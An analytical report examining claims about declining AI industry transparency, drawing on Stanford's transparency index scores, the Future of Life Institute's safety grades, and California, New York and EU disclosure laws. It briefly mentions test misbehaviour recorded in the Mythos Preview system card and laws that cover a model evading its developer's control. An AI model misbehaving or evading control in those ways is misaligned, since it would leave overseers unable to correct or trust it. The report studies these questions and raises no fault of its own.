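| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | – | 26 | – | Researchers |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | 55 | 18 | −37 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | – | 14 | – | Researchers |
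| xAI | Grok 3 | – | 14 | – | Researchers |

(The 2024 figures for AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic and Google follow from published changes in their scores.)

These scores average 40.7, which is rounded to 41 on Stanford's official page. Wan and colleagues dropped the decimal and wrote 40 in their summary, and Axios used that figure. The average therefore fell by about 17 points, not 18.

Very few companies scored near the average. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, average 78. The next seven, from Anthropic down to Alibaba, average 36, and the remaining three average 15. No company scored between 46 and 66.

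IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition. It earned every upstream point and is the only company that gives outsiders access to its training data and describes the data well enough for them to recreate it. It also filled in the form carefully, and almost every answer follows the format of the sample the researchers supplied for that question.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all rank in the middle of the index. They are the only scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very good one. That is plausible, but five companies are too few to prove it.

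Anthropic and OpenAI disclose much the same things. They got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Anthropic scored on 13 of the other 15. OpenAI did better only on its policy for keeping and deleting users' data and on its scheme for rewarding people who report flaws. Anthropic was 11 points more open on this measure, although the column treats the two companies as equally secretive.

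### Companies that sell to businesses

The four companies that sell mainly to businesses (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer) average 68, and the other nine average 29. The difference is largest upstream, where the four earned around five times as many points as the others.

Wan and colleagues think business customers ask for more transparency than consumers do. A person chatting on a phone rarely cares where a model's training data came from, but a bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of its risks, including legal trouble over that data. IBM advertises its models partly on trust.

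The comparison is flawed because companies that write their own reports tend to score higher, and all four of these companies did so while most of the others did not. Google, Meta and OpenAI also wrote their own and average 36, so a large gap remains even among companies that did. Selling to businesses seems to help some companies, but it doesn't guarantee openness. Amazon scored only 39, less than Anthropic or Google.

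Releasing a model openly doesn't guarantee transparency. The five companies that let anyone download their main model score higher on average than the other eight, but only because of IBM and AI21 Labs. The other three, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, have far better-known open models and average 30.

### What companies disclose least

Companies disclose least about the properties of their training data, such as its size, languages and subject matter. They earned 15% of the available points there, and eight of the thirteen earned none. Only IBM names the sources of the data it licenses, even though reporters have covered many licensing deals.

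Companies have a legal reason not to disclose their training data, because naming a dataset could lead to a copyright lawsuit. Copyright owners have sued several of them, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one case.

Computing power is the other big gap in the upstream group, where companies earned 26% of the points. Most companies name the supplier of their computers, but only IBM and Writer disclose how much computing the final training run took. Google said that this number, combined with other details, could help competitors work out its approach and help attackers find weaknesses. The concern about competitors is more convincing than the one about security. IBM and Writer are also the only companies to disclose what their models cost to build, about $10 million for IBM and $7 million to $8 million for Writer. Both spent far less than the frontier labs do, so they probably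 have less to lose by disclosing the figures.

Ten companies disclose nothing about the energy, water or carbon emissions involved in building their models.

Companies earned only 25% of the points for data on how people use their models and 29% for questions on impact, such as which businesses and governments use them. No company gives detailed figures on how much people use its main model. Anthropic does better than most because it has published studies of what people do with Claude.

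The risk scores matter most for the danger that concerned Axios. Twelve of the thirteen companies published tests of their model's capabilities, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of its risks at release. Good capability scores help sell a model, whereas evidence of risk could be used against the company in court. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so outsiders can't tell how many answers a model had already seen.

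Companies are much more open about what they have to tell customers anyway. They earned 69% of the points for rules on acceptable use and the same share for questions about the release, such as terms of use and lists of changes. All thirteen publish both documents.

### Three editions and three methods

The researchers have changed how they collect information each time, which makes the averages hard to compare.

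| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest score | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) | Researchers searched public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies wrote reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 (IBM) | Companies wrote seven reports, researchers wrote six |

According to Fortune (2023), Meta led the 2023 index with an "unimpressive" 54, followed by Hugging Face with 53. Amazon was last with 12.

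Seven months later the average was 21 points higher. The eight developers that appeared in both editions all improved, by 19 points on average, but much of this came from the new method. In writing their reports, companies made information public for the first time on an average of 16.6 indicators. These disclosures ranged from valuable information, such as the amount of computing power used to build a model, to one-sentence explanations from several companies that they did not use human workers to create training data.

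The 2024 edition also covered only companies that had agreed to write a report, which were 14 of the 19 the researchers asked. The average of 58 therefore came from volunteers, who were probably more open than the industry as a whole.

### Where the 17 points went

An average score can fall even if no company discloses less. If three companies score 60, 50 and 40, their average is 50. Adding a fourth company that scores 10 lowers the average to 40.

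Something similar happened in 2025, when the researchers rescored nine companies from the 2024 list, dropped five and added four. The published scores are enough to split the fall into three steps.

| Step | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 companies in 2024 | 58.0 | |
| Take out the five that were not scored again | 55.3 | −2.7 |
| Give the remaining nine their 2025 scores | 49.2 | −6.1 |
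| Add the four new companies | 40.7 | −8.5 |

The five companies that left the index had averaged about 63, including the 2024 leader, which scored 85. The four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. Together, these changes took about 11 points off the average. Only the other six points of the drop came from companies that the researchers scored twice.

Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI are important developers with low scores, so an average that leaves them out overstates how transparent the industry is. If all four newcomers had been in the 2024 edition with the same scores, that year's average would have been about 50. The 2025 average therefore probably represents the industry better than the 2024 one, but the difference between the two is a poor measure of how much companies changed.

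#### Harder questions

The six-point fall among the nine companies also partly reflects a change in the questions. In 2025, the researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones, and made the other 36 by changing, splitting or merging old ones.

Many of the new questions are stricter, and some cover subjects companies had not been asked about before, such as data generated by other models. Others are easier, since a company now needs to name only its five largest sources of each kind of data and can earn some points by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure. The changes probably lowered scores overall, since Stanford's official page says the researchers raised the bar for several indicators.

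Nobody can tell how much the new questions lowered the score. The best test would be to score the 2025 reports on the 2024 questions, but Wan and colleagues don't report doing this. Writer and IBM did much better on the new questions than on the old ones, so a company willing to disclose enough could still score well.

#### Who wrote the report

All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024. Seven did so again in 2025, and their average score fell only slightly, from 56 to 54. The researchers wrote the 2025 reports for the other two, Anthropic and Mistral, whose average fell from 53 to 32. Those two lost 42 of the 55 points that the nine companies lost in total, and Mistral alone lost 37.

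In the 2025 edition, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and those that didn't averaged 25. Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. A company can report facts that outsiders would never find, such as how it organises its staff. Companies that refuse to write a report may also be more secretive in general.

Companies that didn't write their own reports seem to have scored lower both because they were less open and because of the method used to score them. Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators for which the method should hardly matter, because a company either has published the item, such as a model anyone can download, or hasn't. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 of these six points, compared with 3.5 for the rest. That gap was much smaller than the one on the full set of questions.

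If the researchers had kept the 2024 rule and scored only companies that volunteered, the average would have fallen from 58 to 54 rather than to 40. That would also have been misleading, because it would have hidden how many companies no longer wanted to take part. In 2024, 74% of the companies they contacted agreed to write a report, but in 2025 only 30% did. Declining is also a kind of retreat, although a company that declines may still cooperate. Anthropic, for example, wrote no report but discussed its draft scores with the researchers at length, and its score fell by only five points.

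#### Companies that did disclose less

Meta is the clearest case of a company disclosing less. It wrote its own report in both years, so the method can't explain its fall from 60 to 31, and it lost points in all three groups. Meta's technical report for Llama 2, an earlier model, listed the kinds of harmful request the model should handle with care, but Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. In 2024 it also disclosed the number of chips it used for training, but in 2025 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours of use.

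OpenAI's 14-point fall also includes some direct reversals. It named Microsoft Azure as its computing supplier in 2024 but didn't name a supplier in 2025. It once described in some detail how it caught people misusing GPT-4 and what it did about them, while the system card for o3 has much less detail on this.

Even AI21 Labs, which finished third, disclosed less than before. For its earlier model, it had reported training on 1.2 trillion tokens and published figures for computing power, energy and carbon emissions. It disclosed none of these for its 2025 model.

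Mistral had the largest fall, from 55 to 18, but it is harder to judge. The researchers scored it in 2024 on Mistral 7B, which anyone could download, and in 2025 on Medium 3, which the public could not. Its upstream score fell from 15 to zero. The questions, the type of model and who wrote the report all changed at once, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the fall. Still, Mistral chose to keep its main model closed, and that left the public with less information.

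Companies became somewhat more open about how they protect their models from theft. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the White House they would protect their models from theft had published nothing about how they were doing it by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of the thirteen companies described their protections, some of them because the researchers had asked.

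#### What the researchers claimed

Wan and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems, listing the different questions, companies, reporting methods and models as possible causes of the fall. They also compare the nine companies that appeared in both years. Seven scored lower, by 15 points on average, and two scored much higher. This comparison supports the column's claim better than the two averages do, though it still doesn't correct for the harder questions.

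Their public statements were less careful. In the summary of their paper, they wrote that the progress of 2024 "has deteriorated". Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article by four of the researchers, introduces the two averages with the words "With this change in criteria in mind", but its title leaves out that caveat. The article also doesn't explain how much the four new companies lowered the average. A journalist who read only the article could easily have attributed the whole fall to a change in companies' behaviour.

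Six companies have appeared in all three editions: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Their average score rose from 36 in 2023 to 54 in 2024, then fell to 43 in 2025. The net increase since 2023 came almost entirely from AI21 Labs and Amazon, which had started very low. Over the same two years, Anthropic gained 10 points and Google gained one. OpenAI lost 13 and Meta lost 23, which took them from the top two places among the six to the bottom two.

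## Whether the most capable models are the least transparent

VandeHei and Allen wrote that AI companies are becoming less transparent as their models become more powerful. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the opening chapter of the AI Index Report, makes a stronger claim in its first highlight: "the most capable models are now the least transparent." That claim is close to true for training data and computing power, but wrong about disclosure as a whole.

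### What the claim rests on

The explanation under the highlight doesn't quite match it. Stanford's researchers write that developers no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for "several of the most resource-intensive systems", including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. "Resource-intensive" describes how much went into a model, not how well it performs, and the explanation covers only one kind of information.

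The data come from Epoch AI, whose staff choose notable models by hand, looking for those that advanced the field, mattered historically or attracted many citations. Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a complete count of models. In February 2026 the list included 95 models from 2025, and companies alone had built 87 of them.

Developers released 80 of those 95 models without their training code and made the code open source for only four. These figures are weak support for the claim that the most capable models are the least transparent, because they count strong and weak models alike. Withholding training code can't distinguish the most capable models if 84% of all notable models come without it.

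The number is also weak evidence of recent change, because the chapter's chart shows 80 such models in 2024 as well, out of 98. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a revised edition using Epoch's list from late April, has 81 out of 102 for 2025, a slightly smaller share than the year before. The longer trend is real, though. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open-source training code as without any.

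The evidence on dataset sizes and training duration fits the claim better. Both rose through the early 2020s, until leading models were training on tens of trillions of tokens for more than 100 days. Recent data are incomplete because the big labs disclose little. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, probably for the same reason.

Epoch can still estimate computing power from a company's hardware or from the arithmetic a model requires. When neither method works, it infers the figure from benchmark scores, so models from the most secretive companies may count as "resource-intensive" partly because they do well on tests.

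Lynch (2026) used the more cautious wording "among the least transparent" in *Inside the AI Index*, Stanford's own summary. Lynch also credited the transparency index with finding that the most capable models often come with the least disclosure. Wan and colleagues had made the narrower point that developers are most secretive about computing power for the models thought to have used the most.

### Scores beside ability

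A fair test needs a measure of ability that doesn't come from the developers. The AI Index Report has a small one, a chart of results on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, drawn mainly from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The chart includes four of the companies in the transparency index.

| Company | AIME 2025 result | Transparency index |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 95.7% | 41 |
| OpenAI | 94.3% | 35 |
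| xAI | 92.7% | 14 |
| Anthropic | 91.3% | 46 |

Anthropic has the lowest maths result and the highest transparency score, which fits the claim. But xAI, which ranks third in maths, is by far the least transparent. The maths results are within five points of each other, while the transparency scores are up to 32 points apart, so ability can't explain much of the difference in transparency.

One competition is a narrow measure, and the tested models are mostly newer than the ones Wan and colleagues scored. A comparison of American and Chinese models in the same report ranked Anthropic's best model first in March 2026, by 2.7%. By that ranking, the company with the most capable model was also the most transparent of the four. The report's co-chairs call the leading models "nearly indistinguishable". Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) found that as little as three percentage points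 separated the top 15 models on some professional tasks, such as legal reasoning.

Olmo 3, the fifth model in the maths chart, supports the claim. It got 78.1% and comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its training data and code. It is less clear whether DeepSeek-R1 supports the claim. It briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and it scored 32 for transparency, close to OpenAI's 35.

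The table groups the other nine companies in the transparency index and shows the share of available points each group earned, calculated from Wan and colleagues' scores.

| Kind of disclosure | Indicators | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | AI21 Labs, IBM, Writer | Other six companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and computing power | 26 | 10% | 73% | 13% |
| Abilities, risks and safeguards | 14 | 38% | 64% | 21% |
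| Use and effects after release | 19 | 28% | 79% | 13% |
| Whole index | 100 | 34% | 78% | 27% |

(The first three rows leave out some smaller subjects, so they don't add up to 100 indicators.)

The four leading labs average 34 and the other nine companies average 44, which appears to support the claim, but the gap depends heavily on IBM. Without IBM, the others average 37. The four labs also have a higher median than the rest, at 38 compared with 32.

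The claim is closest to true in the first row. On computing power alone, the four labs earned 6% of the points, compared with 15% for the other six companies. But the labs did nearly twice as well as those six on abilities, risks and safeguards. Mistral and Midjourney earned no points for training inputs, and neither is known for having the most powerful models.

Thirteen companies are too few to support a much stronger conclusion. If xAI disclosed as much as Anthropic, the four labs' average would rise from 34 to 42. The three most open companies also differ from the labs in other ways. They sell mainly to businesses, and IBM and Writer each spent $10 million or less on the model that was scored. Secrecy may depend more on how much money is at stake than on how capable a model is, but the two are too closely linked to separate in such a small group.

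### More pages about risk, fewer facts about training

"Transparency" covers at least four kinds of information. The table includes three: what went into a model, what it can do and how it might be dangerous, and what happens once people use it. The fourth is information about the company itself, such as who can stop a release and what protects employees who report problems.

A lab can disclose less about training while publishing more about risk. OpenAI stopped naming its computing supplier in 2025, but it still published risk tests and was one of only three companies to publish evidence of how well its safeguards worked.

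Anthropic's system cards have become much longer. The Claude 4card, from May 2025, has about 120 pages. The Mythos Preview card, from eleven months later, has about 245, including long accounts of the model's misbehaviour in tests and about one page on its training data. Anthropic was already disclosing less about training by the time of Claude 4. Fewer companies were then describing the stages of training and the purpose of each than in previous editions of the transparency index, and Wan and colleagues named Anthropic as an example.

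Longer system cards aren't always more informative. Newer cards can omit information that older ones included, as OpenAI's o3 card did with misuse. Most of the safety tests in system cards are also the developer's own, which makes the results hard to compare. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) checked whether the developers of seven well-known models had reported results on nine common ability tests and nine common tests of safety and responsibility. Google reported results on eight ability tests and no safety tests for Gemini 3. Anthropic reported results on eight ability tests and three safety tests for Claude Opus 4.5, the only model with results on more than two of the safety tests.

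Stanford's researchers accept that the labs do plenty of safety testing internally. But the developers publish almost no results from shared safety tests, so a customer can't compare Claude and Gemini on safety as easily as on mathematics.

### The AI Safety Index

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* ranks Anthropic first among nine companies. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Ten indicators concern information sharing. The rest cover risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance and "existential safety" (plans for keeping control of much more powerful AI).

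The experts used public documents and the companies' survey answers, with a cut-off of June 3, 2026. Each expert gave letter grades and chose how to weight each indicator, and the institute averaged the results. Eight of the nine companies are also in the transparency index.

| Company | Transparency index, 2025 | Information sharing, 2026 | Overall safety grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | B+ | C+ |
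| Google (DeepMind) | 41 | B− | C |
| OpenAI | 35 | B− | C |
| DeepSeek | 32 | D− | F |
| Meta | 31 | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | D | D− |
| Mistral | 18 | D− | F |
| xAI | 14 | D | F |

(The ninth company, Z.ai, got a D− overall. It did not reply when Stanford's team contacted it.)

Among the companies in both the transparency index and the safety index, Anthropic ranks first in each. The three companies that rank above it in the transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, aren't in the safety index.

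Anthropic's score of 46 looks low mainly because a third of the transparency index is about what goes into a model. Anthropic earned at most three of those 34 points, but about 65% of the other 66. The safety index puts far more weight on safety policies and risk testing, where Anthropic publishes a lot. Its reviewers also praised Anthropic for publishing its system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and its specifications for how its models should behave. They were also judging evidence from a year later than the transparency index, after Anthropic had published several long system cards.

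Anthropic led the safety index with only a C+ overall and a D+ for existential safety.

The two lists differ most on DeepSeek. Stanford gave it points for disclosing the size of its training data, its hardware and how long the final training run took. These disclosures help little in the safety index, whose reviewers told DeepSeek to publish a full safety framework because it had none.

The safety index is harder to check than Stanford's. Reviewers can weight the evidence as they like, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell exactly why Anthropic got a B+ instead of a B. Some reviewers also campaign on AI, such as Sneha Revanur, who runs Encode, which lobbies for regulation. The grades may still be right, but they are expert opinions, whereas Stanford publishes a reason for every point in its scores.

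Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused on another of the index's findings, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Retreating on safety is different from retreating on transparency, because a company can be completely open about abandoning a promise. Critics could attack these changes partly because the companies had published their policies.

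### Why labs say less about training

Google explains what it withholds better than most companies do. It declined to disclose information on 30 of Stanford's 100 indicators and gave specific reasons for some. Amazon acknowledged withholding information on 33, and Anthropic gave its stock answer for 27.

#### Competition

Wan and colleagues answer Google's worry about rivals by pointing out that IBM earned every upstream point, so nothing in the industry makes this kind of openness impossible. DeepSeek is a better example than IBM, which isn't racing to build the most capable model. DeepSeek competes much more directly with the American labs and still disclosed its hardware and the size of its training data.

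The competition argument is strongest for new training methods and weakest for rough totals, such as the size of the training data. Stanford asks for that size to only one significant figure, and it is hard to see how a rival could use it to copy a model.

#### Copyright

Stanford's researchers don't really dispute that describing training data can invite lawsuits. They treat litigation as one reason market pressure won't fix the problem. Their article for Stanford HAI calls the subjects that have stayed secret for three years "ripe for policy intervention".

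Companies probably stay silent about their training data mainly because of copyright, but that is a poor reason for the public to accept, because the writers and artists whose work may be in a dataset have one of the strongest claims to know what it contains. Silence doesn't prove wrongdoing, since a company can be sued even over data it had every right to use. IBM uses the issue as a selling point, contrasting its own models with ones "trained on pirated data".

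#### Security

Google says that details of its training data could help people poison that data by planting material online in the hope that a model will learn from it. It also argues that technical details could help attackers reverse-engineer its models.

Wan and colleagues answer by pointing to the indicator on model theft, which covers how a company stops people from stealing its model. This is the disclosure most likely to help a thief, yet Anthropic and Google, which both cite security elsewhere, disclosed enough to earn the point. The researchers think a company can give that much detail with little or no loss of security. Their answer is good on theft but doesn't address data poisoning, where an attacker who knew a model's five largest data sources would have a better idea of where to plant harmful data.

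#### Missing information

Some companies say they don't have the figures. Google points out that the industry has no standard way to measure environmental impact, and a company that rents its computers may not know how much electricity they use. To allow for this, Stanford's team in 2025 generally gave credit to companies that named the supplier holding a missing figure, but most companies still earned no credit for energy, carbon or water.

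### Who benefits, and who can check

Information about training is mostly useful to people outside the industry: copyright owners, researchers who want to repeat the work, and communities that share a power grid with a data centre. It is also very hard to verify. Anyone who downloads an open model can count its parameters, but outsiders have to take a list of data sources on trust unless the company lets them see the data. Of the thirteen companies, only IBM allows this.

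Test results on a model's abilities are useful to buyers and investors, and to the developer for marketing. Outsiders can check the results by rerunning the tests, at least once the model is on sale. The AI Index Report notes that independent tests don't always confirm what developers report. Only AI21 Labs and IBM publish the code and prompts needed to repeat their tests exactly.

Risk results matter to anyone the model might harm, including people who never use it. They are harder to check than ability results because the most worrying tests involve weapons or hacking, and developers can't safely publish every detail. The best substitute for full publication is testing by a group the company doesn't control. Five of the thirteen companies name the outside groups they hire to assess risks, though a hired tester still depends on the company for access. The public can't run its own tests on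 a restricted model such as Mythos Preview.

Only the company has full records of how people use its model. Anthropic's studies of what people do with Claude, one of which covered a million conversations, are useful to economists and regulators, but nobody outside the company can repeat them without the same records. Outsiders can roughly check for harm using public sources. The AI Incident Database, which relies largely on press reports, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, according to Stanford HAI. It misses incidents journalists don't hear about and covers English-speaking countries best.

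Disclosures about the company itself help employees, investors and regulators judge whether anyone could stop a dangerous release. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without top executives' approval. Its reviewers also objected that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the internal safety group. A published policy can also differ from what a company does. Meta's whistleblower policy looked reasonable, but the reviewers thought Meta had undermined it by enforcing an agreement that stops people from criticising the company.

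## What the law required AI companies to disclose

The Axios column's opening list said the federal government required "zero transparency", and the body of the column said there were no "meaningful requirements" to disclose how models are trained. On April 29, 2026, the first claim was almost true. The second was wrong, because California and the European Union (EU) both required developers to publish limited information about their training data.

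A disclosure requirement is a legal duty to publish information or give it to a regulator. People often confuse these requirements with other ways governments influence AI developers.

| Tool | What the government does | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure requirement | Makes a developer publish or report information | California's SB 53 |
| Testing before release | Examines a model before the public can use it | The voluntary 30-day review in President Trump's June order |
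| Licensing | Forbids release without permission | No US law, though the June takedown of Anthropic's models had a similar effect |
| Purchasing | Sets conditions for selling to agencies, or refuses to buy | The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk |

A government can test a model thoroughly without the public learning anything from it, so more oversight doesn't always mean more transparency.

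### Federal law when the column appeared

The federal government once required companies building the most powerful AI models to report to it. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect their training plans, their measures for protecting models from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous (Federal Register, 2023). The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

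The order specifically required companies to report test results on finding software vulnerabilities and building exploits. If it had still been in force in 2026, and if Claude Mythos Preview was above the threshold, Anthropic would have had to report on the ability that led it to withhold the model.

The order required companies to send these reports to the government but not to publish them. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalized the rule. Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, and nothing had replaced the reporting requirement by the time of the column.

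The remaining arrangements were voluntary. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements gave the public no information about the tests and left out some frontier companies. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements on May 5, six days after the column, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

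The administration was also trying to get rid of state rules. In December 2025, Trump signed an order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. The order singled out laws that might force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones.

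An executive order can't repeal a state law, and agencies were late in carrying out this one. Axios (2026) reported on April 24 that they had neither completed nor announced three steps due on March 11, including guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on how consumer protection law applies to AI. California's laws therefore still applied when the column came out.

VandeHei and Allen's "zero" is slightly too strong. No federal law specifically required AI developers to tell the public about their models, but some general laws covered AI companies too. The FTC could act against deceptive claims about an AI product, as with any other product, and listed companies such as Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, had to tell investors about important risks. In December 2025, the White House budget office also told agencies to obtain basic documentation from companies that sell them language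 models, but this was a condition of purchase and did not require public disclosure.

### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the important duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, and Anthropic's 2025 revenue was about nine times that.

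A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It can weaken its commitments as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

By the day it deploys a new frontier model, a developer must also put a transparency report on its website. The report has to include:

- a way to contact the company
- the release date, the supported languages and the kinds of output
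- the intended uses and any general restrictions on use
- for large developers, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

A system card that contains this information counts as the report.

SB 53 narrowly defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

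Some of the required disclosures go to the government rather than the public. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the office must publish an anonymised summary of the incidents each year, starting in 2027.

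The definition of an incident is also narrow. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, counts only if someone is hurt or killed. The forum members who got into Mythos Preview in April apparently neither took the weights nor injured anyone, so Anthropic probably had no duty under SB 53 to report the breach.

Only the state's attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks the law, and the penalty can be up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much in revenue about every 11 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. The fine alone is unlikely to deter it, although a public lawsuit over a false safety report would embarrass a company that markets itself on safety.

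SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose a model's training data, its number of parameters or the computing power used to train it. Without the computing power figure, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a model is above the law's threshold. California's legislators seem to have noticed this, because they told the state's Department of Technology to consider, by January 2027, whether people outside a company can verify which models the law covers.

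### California's training-data law

AB 2013, which also took effect on January 1, 2026, does cover training data. *Civil Code section 3111*, as published by Public.Law, requires a developer to post documentation about its training data on its website before making a generative AI system publicly available to Californians, whether or not they pay to use it. The law has no threshold for revenue or computing power, so a small start-up has the same duty as OpenAI.

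The documentation must summarize the datasets, including their sources or owners, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected them. Developers must also give the number of data points, but a range is enough.

The law's weak point is that it requires only a "high-level" summary. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025), a note to the law firm's clients, warned that the law doesn't define the term, contains no compliance mechanism and doesn't mention trade secrets. A developer could plausibly argue that "public web pages and licensed data" is a high-level description of its sources. A court might disagree, but someone would first have to bring a case under a more general law.

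xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block AB 2013 shortly before it took effect, arguing among other things that the law violates its right to free speech. In March, a federal judge in Los Angeles refused to suspend the law because xAI had not yet shown that it was likely to win, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

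CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* expected a decision in the appeal later in 2026. CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, objects that xAI is claiming trade secrets in material it took from other people. The objection is sound for any single book or web page, but xAI has a more reasonable interest in hiding its overall selection, since choosing good data is a large part of making a good model. Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply with the law, which suggests they didn't think a high-level summary would reveal much.

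### New York and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Like SB 53, it requires large frontier developers to publish how they handle severe risks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers. The act does not take effect until January 1, 2027, so companies did not have to comply with it when the column appeared.

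The EU's AI Act requires the most disclosure about training. Since August 2, 2025, a company that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to publish a summary of the content it used for training and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

The European Commission's template for the public summary requires a developer to name its main public datasets and list the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, measured by the amount of content it took from each. The developer must also say whether it used customers' data or text generated by other models. It only has to give the amount of text as one of three ranges, the highest of which is anything above 10 trillion tokens. Nearly all leading models would be in that range. Stanford's transparency index calls for more precision than this,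 but not for the list of domains.

Developers must also keep technical documentation that covers the model's design, parameter count, training process, computing power and energy use. They must give it to the EU's AI Office if asked but don't have to publish it. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations have further duties, including assessing risks and reporting serious incidents.

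| Law | Who it covers | What the public gets | In force on April 29, 2026? | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | A risk framework and a report on each new model | Yes | $1 million per violation |
| AB 2013 (California) | Developers of generative AI available to Californians | A high-level summary of training data | Yes | None specified |
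| RAISE Act (New York) | Large frontier developers | A safety framework | No, starts January 1, 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| AI Act (EU) | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market | A summary of training content | Yes, but without fines until August 2, 2026 | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Three percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue is about $140 million, so the EU's potential fine is far larger than California's. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* said the EU's legal minimum already exceeded what most labs disclosed voluntarily. It added that enforcement by member states was still getting started, but the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models and has had the power to impose fines only since August.

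### What Anthropic had to publish for Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview three weeks before the column and gave it only to selected organisations, which makes it a good test of these laws. The table compares Anthropic's duties under this limited release with those it would have had if it had sold the model to everyone. The comparison assumes the model was above the computing thresholds, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

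| Rule | Restricted release | General release | Where the information goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law | Nothing | Nothing | – |
| SB 53, for the public | Risk framework and transparency report | The same | Anthropic's website |
| SB 53, for the state | Summaries of risks from internal use | The same | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| AB 2013 | Probably nothing | Training-data documentation | Anthropic's website |
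| RAISE Act | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | – |
| AI Act | Training summary, if Anthropic supplied the model in the EU | The same | Anthropic's website, with technical details for the AI Office on request |

SB 53 applied to Mythos Preview even though the public couldn't use it. Under the law, a developer deploys a model by making it available to any third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Project Glasswing's partners were using Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software, so Anthropic had deployed it.

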